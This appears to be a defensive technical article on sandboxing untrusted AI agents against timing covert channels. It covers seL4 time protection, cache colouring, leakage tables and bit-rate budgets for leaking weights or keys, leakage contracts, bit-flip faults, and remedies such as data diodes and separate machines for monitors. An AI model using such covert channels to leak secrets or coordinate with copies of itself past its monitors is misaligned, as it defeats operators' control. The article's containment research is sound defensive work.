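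This hardware retains traces of whatever ran recently. If two sandboxes take turns on one processor core and the first uses a lot of memory, its data pushes the second's data out of the cache, and the second runs more slowly on its next turn. The second sandbox's speed therefore depends on what the first one did, even though the second has read none of the first's data.

For example, the second sandbox's next task might take 80 microseconds if the first used little memory and 95 if it used a lot. Noninterference would hold in a model without a clock but fail in one where the second sandbox could read a clock, as real programs usually can.

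### Accidental leaks and deliberate ones

*Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways that information can leak through such effects. In a side channel, a program unintentionally leaks information through its normal work. In a covert channel, the program that holds the information deliberately sends it to a cooperating receiver, so the leak can be as fast as the hardware allows.

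Containment has to guard against deliberate leaks, which are harder to prevent than accidental ones. Careful programming can stop a cryptographic library from accidentally leaking its keys, but a hostile model can't be relied on to program carefully, so the protection must work without its cooperation.

Ge and colleagues do not try to stop covert channels between customers of a public cloud, because a customer's virtual machine can already communicate with the outside world. Many AI agents can too. An agent that can send e-mail does not need a cache timing channel to leak data, so closing timing channels is worthwhile only for a sandbox whose ordinary outputs the operator tightly restricts.

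### Time protection in seL4

Ge and colleagues built an experimental version of seL4 with what they call time protection. It divides programs into security domains, which could be sandboxes, and prevents them from affecting each other's timing through shared hardware. The large caches are divided between domains by a method called colouring. Each page of memory can occupy only certain parts of a large cache, and pages that compete for the same part have the same colour. If each domain gets pages of different colours, their data never compete. For a cache of size *S*, in which any piece of data has *w* possible places, and a page size of *P*:

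number of colours = *S* ÷ (*w* × *P*)

The Arm chip in the study had a 1,024-kilobyte second-level cache with *w* = 16. With 4-kilobyte pages, that gives 16 colours. The x86 chip's 32-kilobyte first-level cache had *w* = 8, which gives only one colour, so the kernel can't divide it and has to clear it instead.

The design has five requirements:

1. When a core passes from one domain to another, the kernel clears the core's small caches, branch predictor and similar hardware.
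2. Each domain has its own copy of the kernel's code and of nearly all its data, because the kernel leaves traces in the cache too.
3. The kernel uses the little data that domains still share in a predictable way.
4. Switching between domains always takes the same time.
5. A device can interrupt the processor only while the domain it belongs to is running.

The fourth requirement is necessary because clearing a cache takes longer if the previous domain changed a lot of data. If clearing took 10 microseconds after one task and 40 after another, the next domain could tell the tasks apart by when its turn began. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed period, at least as long as the worst case, has passed. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), the system's designer can set this period for each domain. A guarantee needs a sound worst-case figure, which Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues were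 still working out in July 2026 (*Resurrecting seL4’s WCET Analysis*, 2026).

### Leakage before and after

To measure leakage, Ge and colleagues had one program send random symbols while another recorded timings. They estimated how much information the timings revealed about each symbol on average, in thousandths of a bit. Random variation can look like a small leak, so they calculated a noise limit for each measurement and treated only results above it as evidence of a leak.

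| Shared hardware | Chip | Unprotected | With time protection | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel code in the cache | x86 | 790 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| First-level data cache | x86 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second-level cache | x86 | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Second-level cache | Arm | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Time taken to clear caches | Arm | 1,400 | 16.3 | 24.6 |

When the test partitioned the programs' memory but not the kernel, the channel through kernel code still carried one symbol every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits a second. With full protection, the rate fell to about 0.3 bits a second, and the researchers treat the channel as closed or negligible.

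The second-level cache on x86 still leaked. The researchers mainly blamed the prefetcher, which loads data before a program requests it, because turning off the prefetcher reduced the leak to 6.4 thousandths of a bit. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that the x86 and Arm chips in this line of work had no instruction for clearing some of their internal state and sometimes no way to disable the relevant feature. No operating system could have closed every channel on those chips.

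Researchers have since added the missing instruction to an open-source RISC-V processor, where it takes up 0.4 per cent of the silicon. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) repeated the kernel-code test on that processor in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*. Giving each domain its own kernel reduced the leak from 9.6 to 0.1 thousandths of a bit, which was no more than noise.

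Time protection had little effect on speed. Switching domains on x86 took 30 microseconds instead of less than one, which is 0.3 per cent of a 10-millisecond time slice. In four benchmark runs with half the cache and full protection, programs ran between 5.5 per cent slower and 2 per cent faster. Some ran faster because another program could no longer push their data out of the cache.

These figures leave out idle cores, which would probably be the largest cost for an AI company. Cores share a connection to memory, so code on one core can measure how heavily another core is using it. To stop one domain from deliberately signalling to another this way, Ge and colleagues assume that only one domain runs at a time on the whole processor. On a server with 192 cores, a single sandbox would have to occupy all of them during its turn, and most would sit idle if the agent was running a small script.

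### The unfinished proof

Proving time protection is difficult because nobody knows the exact order in which a program's memory accesses reach the hardware. The compiler and the processor can both change it, and manufacturers do not publish every detail of their caches. Buckley and colleagues avoid the problem by reasoning about a set of addresses instead of a sequence. For each domain *d*, they require:

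touched(*d*) ⊆ partition(*d*)

Here touched(*d*) contains every address that the domain, or the kernel working for it, might use, so the proof covers every possible sequence of accesses within the partition. Under the theorem, no information passes between domains through the modelled hardware state if the kernel satisfies this requirement and some others, and the hardware clears and partitions its state as specified. The theorem assumes a single core running one thread at a time, and it excludes physical effects such as heat and power use.

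The attempt exposed a mistake in the earlier design. Ge and colleagues had tried to make the kernel's remaining shared data predictable by loading all of it into the cache at each switch. Buckley and colleagues realized that this doesn't reliably put the cache into a known state, because the result depends on the cache's rule for discarding data. The original measurements had not revealed the problem.

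Connecting the theorem to seL4 has been slow. Sison (2026) reports in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that recording each address as the kernel touched it caused more than 685 breakages in seL4's existing proofs, on top of those the team had already repaired. The team now gives each domain a fixed set of addresses and proves that the kernel's references never point outside it. In September 2026, the proof for the abstract specification was in progress and the proof for the C code was unfinished. Both proofs are for 64-bit RISC-V and assume that domains never communicate.

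An agent has to receive its work somehow, so it cannot be completely isolated. Even one-way communication to the agent can leak information in the other direction. Suppose an operator's program writes tasks into memory that the agent can only read. The agent's reading changes what a shared cache holds, which can affect the speed of the operator's program. Copying the tasks between separate areas of memory prevents this, with an overhead that Sison puts at roughly 19 to 34 per cent per page. His team is now trying a RISC-V chip whose large cache has adjustable partitions that the kernel can clear one at a time.

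### How much leakage is tolerable

Even a channel that nobody can close completely may be too slow to matter. As with a data centre's outgoing link, the time needed to send a secret is its size divided by the rate. At 1,000 bits a second, a terabyte of model weights (8 × 10¹² bits) would take:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 1,000 = 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 250 years

A 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. The tolerable rate therefore depends on the secret and on how long it has to stay secret:

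rate < size of secret ÷ time it must stay secret

An operator could accept total leakage of about 50,000 bits a second and still protect the weights for five years. A key that has to stay secret for a year can leak only about one bit every 34 hours. Even the 0.3 bits a second that remained in seL4's kernel-code test, if it was a real leak, could in principle carry a 256-bit key in about 14 minutes.

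The limit applies to all channels together. A thousand sandboxes that each leaked 1,000 bits a second could send the terabyte in about three months. Normally, however, the sandbox where an agent runs its commands does not hold the weights, so code running there cannot read them or send them through any channel.

For small secrets, changing the secret can be easier than slowing the channel. If a key expires after an hour, the limit rises to about 0.07 bits a second, about 8,800 times the limit for a key that lasts a year. Better still, a program outside the sandbox can hold the key and make approved requests for the agent. But neither measure prevents two copies of a model from coordinating, since a prearranged signal may need only one bit.

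### Contracts about what a chip reveals

The instruction set is a contract between hardware and software that leaves out timing, which a leakage contract adds. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) explains that a leakage contract lists what each step of a program may reveal. A common contract allows a chip to reveal which way a program branches, which addresses it uses, and the inputs to any instruction whose duration varies.

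Programmers can then write constant-time code, which keeps secrets out of all of these. A function that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake takes longer when more of the guess is right. A constant-time version always checks every character.

Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, proved in Rocq that a small RISC-V-style processor keeps to such a contract. Let contract(*p*, *k*) be everything the contract allows program *p* to reveal when it runs with secret *k*, and let chip(*p*, *k*) be what an observer sees in each clock cycle. In simplified form, the property is that for any two secrets:

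if contract(*p*, *k*₁) = contract(*p*, *k*₂), then chip(*p*, *k*₁) = chip(*p*, *k*₂)

The processor has four stages and includes speculation and interrupts. Lau and colleagues could not complete the proof until they corrected their first contract, which had overlooked a leak. When an interrupt arrives, the processor jumps to an address stored in a special register, so an observer may learn what a program wrote there. An earlier proof about constant-time software had overlooked the same leak.

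They also wrote a verified tool that recognizes constant-time machine code, and used it on a compiled version of the Salsa20 cipher. The two proofs combine into one theorem about the cipher running on the chip, so nobody has to trust the contract or the compiler. People still have to trust the model of memory and a 200-line program that translates the design into a standard hardware language. The theorem covers timing to the nearest clock cycle, but not power use.

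On commercial chips, programmers have to rely on contracts that may be wrong. Lau and colleagues note that the verified cryptographic library HACL\* assumes that multiplication always takes the same time, which is false on some Arm and older Intel-type processors.

Such contracts help a laboratory protect a service that handles keys near an untrusted agent. They do not confine the agent, which can run a program that leaks as much as the contract allows. Time protection needs a different hardware guarantee, that the kernel can clear or partition everything one domain leaves behind. Buckley and colleagues state this guarantee formally but rely on measurements to show that their chip meets it.

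### Larger chips and AI-assisted proofs

MegaBOOM, the biggest configuration of the open-source RISC-V processor BOOM, seems to be the largest design with a proof of this kind. Like most server chips, BOOM runs instructions out of order when that saves time. *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023) had already shown, for a version of BOOM with 46,958 bits of internal state, that the timing of basic arithmetic and multiplication does not depend on the numbers involved. It did not examine instructions that access memory.

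In *Interplay of Efficient Model Checking and Secure Processor Design*, Dong, Wang and colleagues explain why automatic provers struggle with such chips. They stopped a prover after an hour on a small version of BOOM and looked at the invariants it was considering. More than 70 per cent described how the chip works rather than where information flows, and most of those they examined did not help the security proof. Their tool replaces complicated parts of the chip with simpler ones that preserve only the flow of information, and automatically checks each replacement.

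With this tool, they proved that programs using only certain safe instructions do not leak secrets from MegaBOOM's registers through timing. They also verified a defence that delays the use of data the processor has loaded on a guess, to prevent leaks from speculative execution. A more selective version was much harder to verify. Even on a reduced version of the smallest BOOM, the proof needed assumptions added by hand.

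In *SLED-IFV* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a language model suggests how to divide a proof about information flow into easier parts. It might replace a complicated circuit with a short summary of what the circuit does, or list signals that should stay equal in two runs with different secrets. A solver has to prove every suggestion, so a bad one wastes time but cannot lead to a false result. To guard against the empty guarantees that troubled other AI-written proofs, the system also checks that the solver rejects a false summary and a deliberately leaky design. On nine test cases, the method was up to 603 times faster than the solver alone, and it completed two proofs that had timed out after 12 hours.

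In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, Lee and Kang (2026) designed a RISC-V processor, wrote its specifications and initial invariants, and had AI agents write most of the Rocq proof. The theorem holds for any number of cores, a major advance on single-core results. It establishes that the processor computes correctly, but it doesn't cover the caches or show that the processor prevents leaks of secret data.

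None of these proofs covers a commercial server chip or an AI accelerator. AI may soon make such proofs affordable, but a laboratory cannot verify a chip whose design it cannot see. The manufacturers would have to verify the chips themselves or give an independent team access to the designs.

### When the hardware breaks the proof's assumptions

Timing channels exist in hardware that works as designed, but hardware can also fail. In some memory chips, heavy use of one row of cells can disturb the electric charge in neighbouring rows and change the bits they store. Radiation and ageing can also change bits.

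A single changed bit can break isolation that has been formally proved. Suppose an entry in a hypervisor's page table gives a virtual machine access to page 20 (10100 in binary). If the last bit changes, the entry points to page 21 (10101), which may belong to another virtual machine. The theorem about the hypervisor's code is still true, but it no longer guarantees isolation because it assumes that memory changes only when an instruction or a device writes to it.

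Random faults are rare and usually only crash a program, but a hostile program might try to cause faults on purpose, so their natural frequency is a poor guide to the risk. Servers commonly use error-correcting memory. The usual kind corrects one changed bit in a word of data and detects two, but three or more can go undetected. A proof could account for this by assuming that no word ever has more than two changed bits, and somebody would then have to show that the assumption holds for the memory chips. Operators can also keep different sandboxes' data in physically separate parts of memory, or on different machines.

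Power use is another physical effect that most models omit. Cryptographers defend against leaks through power use with masking, which splits a secret into random parts so that no single part reveals it. Desmet, Kundu and Verbauwhede (2026) report in *Masking Out of Order* that the proofs behind masking assume a simpler way of executing programs than modern processors use. They measured power leakage on out-of-order chips and identified several sources of it. An outsider generally needs to be close to the machine to exploit such effects, so guards and locked rooms are a reasonable defence.

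Accelerators need the same scrutiny. The GPUs that run large models have their own caches and memory, and even the Vosti proof does not cover their timing or faults.

### Remedies that need no proof

Removing precise clocks from a sandbox can stop an agent from timing its neighbours to learn their secrets. It doesn't stop the agent from sending information through a timing channel, because the receiver is outside the sandbox and has its own clock. Ge and colleagues consider it infeasible to hide real time from programs except in extremely constrained settings. They mention a system that runs three copies of each program and releases every visible event at the median of the three times, which works but slows programs a lot.

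Physical one-way links, like the data diodes in RAND's data centre design, are much stronger than seL4's one-way shared memory, which could leak backwards because both sides used the same cache. Two machines joined by a diode share no cache. Diodes work well for delivering tasks and data to a sandbox, but results still have to leave by another route.

The operator can limit how fast results leave, and should also control exactly when they leave and how much they contain. If an agent sends one message a second and can choose any of 1,000 moments to send it, the timing of each message can carry almost 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). If a separate machine releases messages only on a fixed schedule and fills any gaps with blank ones, their timing carries no information. A message's text can still carry far more than 10 bits, so a fixed schedule is worthwhile mainly for very restricted outputs, such as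 a yes or no or a single score.

Dedicated machines are probably the best remedy for most laboratories. Programs on separate computers cannot affect each other through a processor's caches or disturb each other's memory. A laboratory can group sandboxes by what they hold and what they can reach, rather than give every agent its own computer, as long as no machine hosts both an isolated sandbox and a program with internet access. Agents on the same machine might still signal to each other, so a model that monitors another should run on a different machine. This arrangement wastes some capacity, but a company with thousands of servers can adopt it now on its existing processors.
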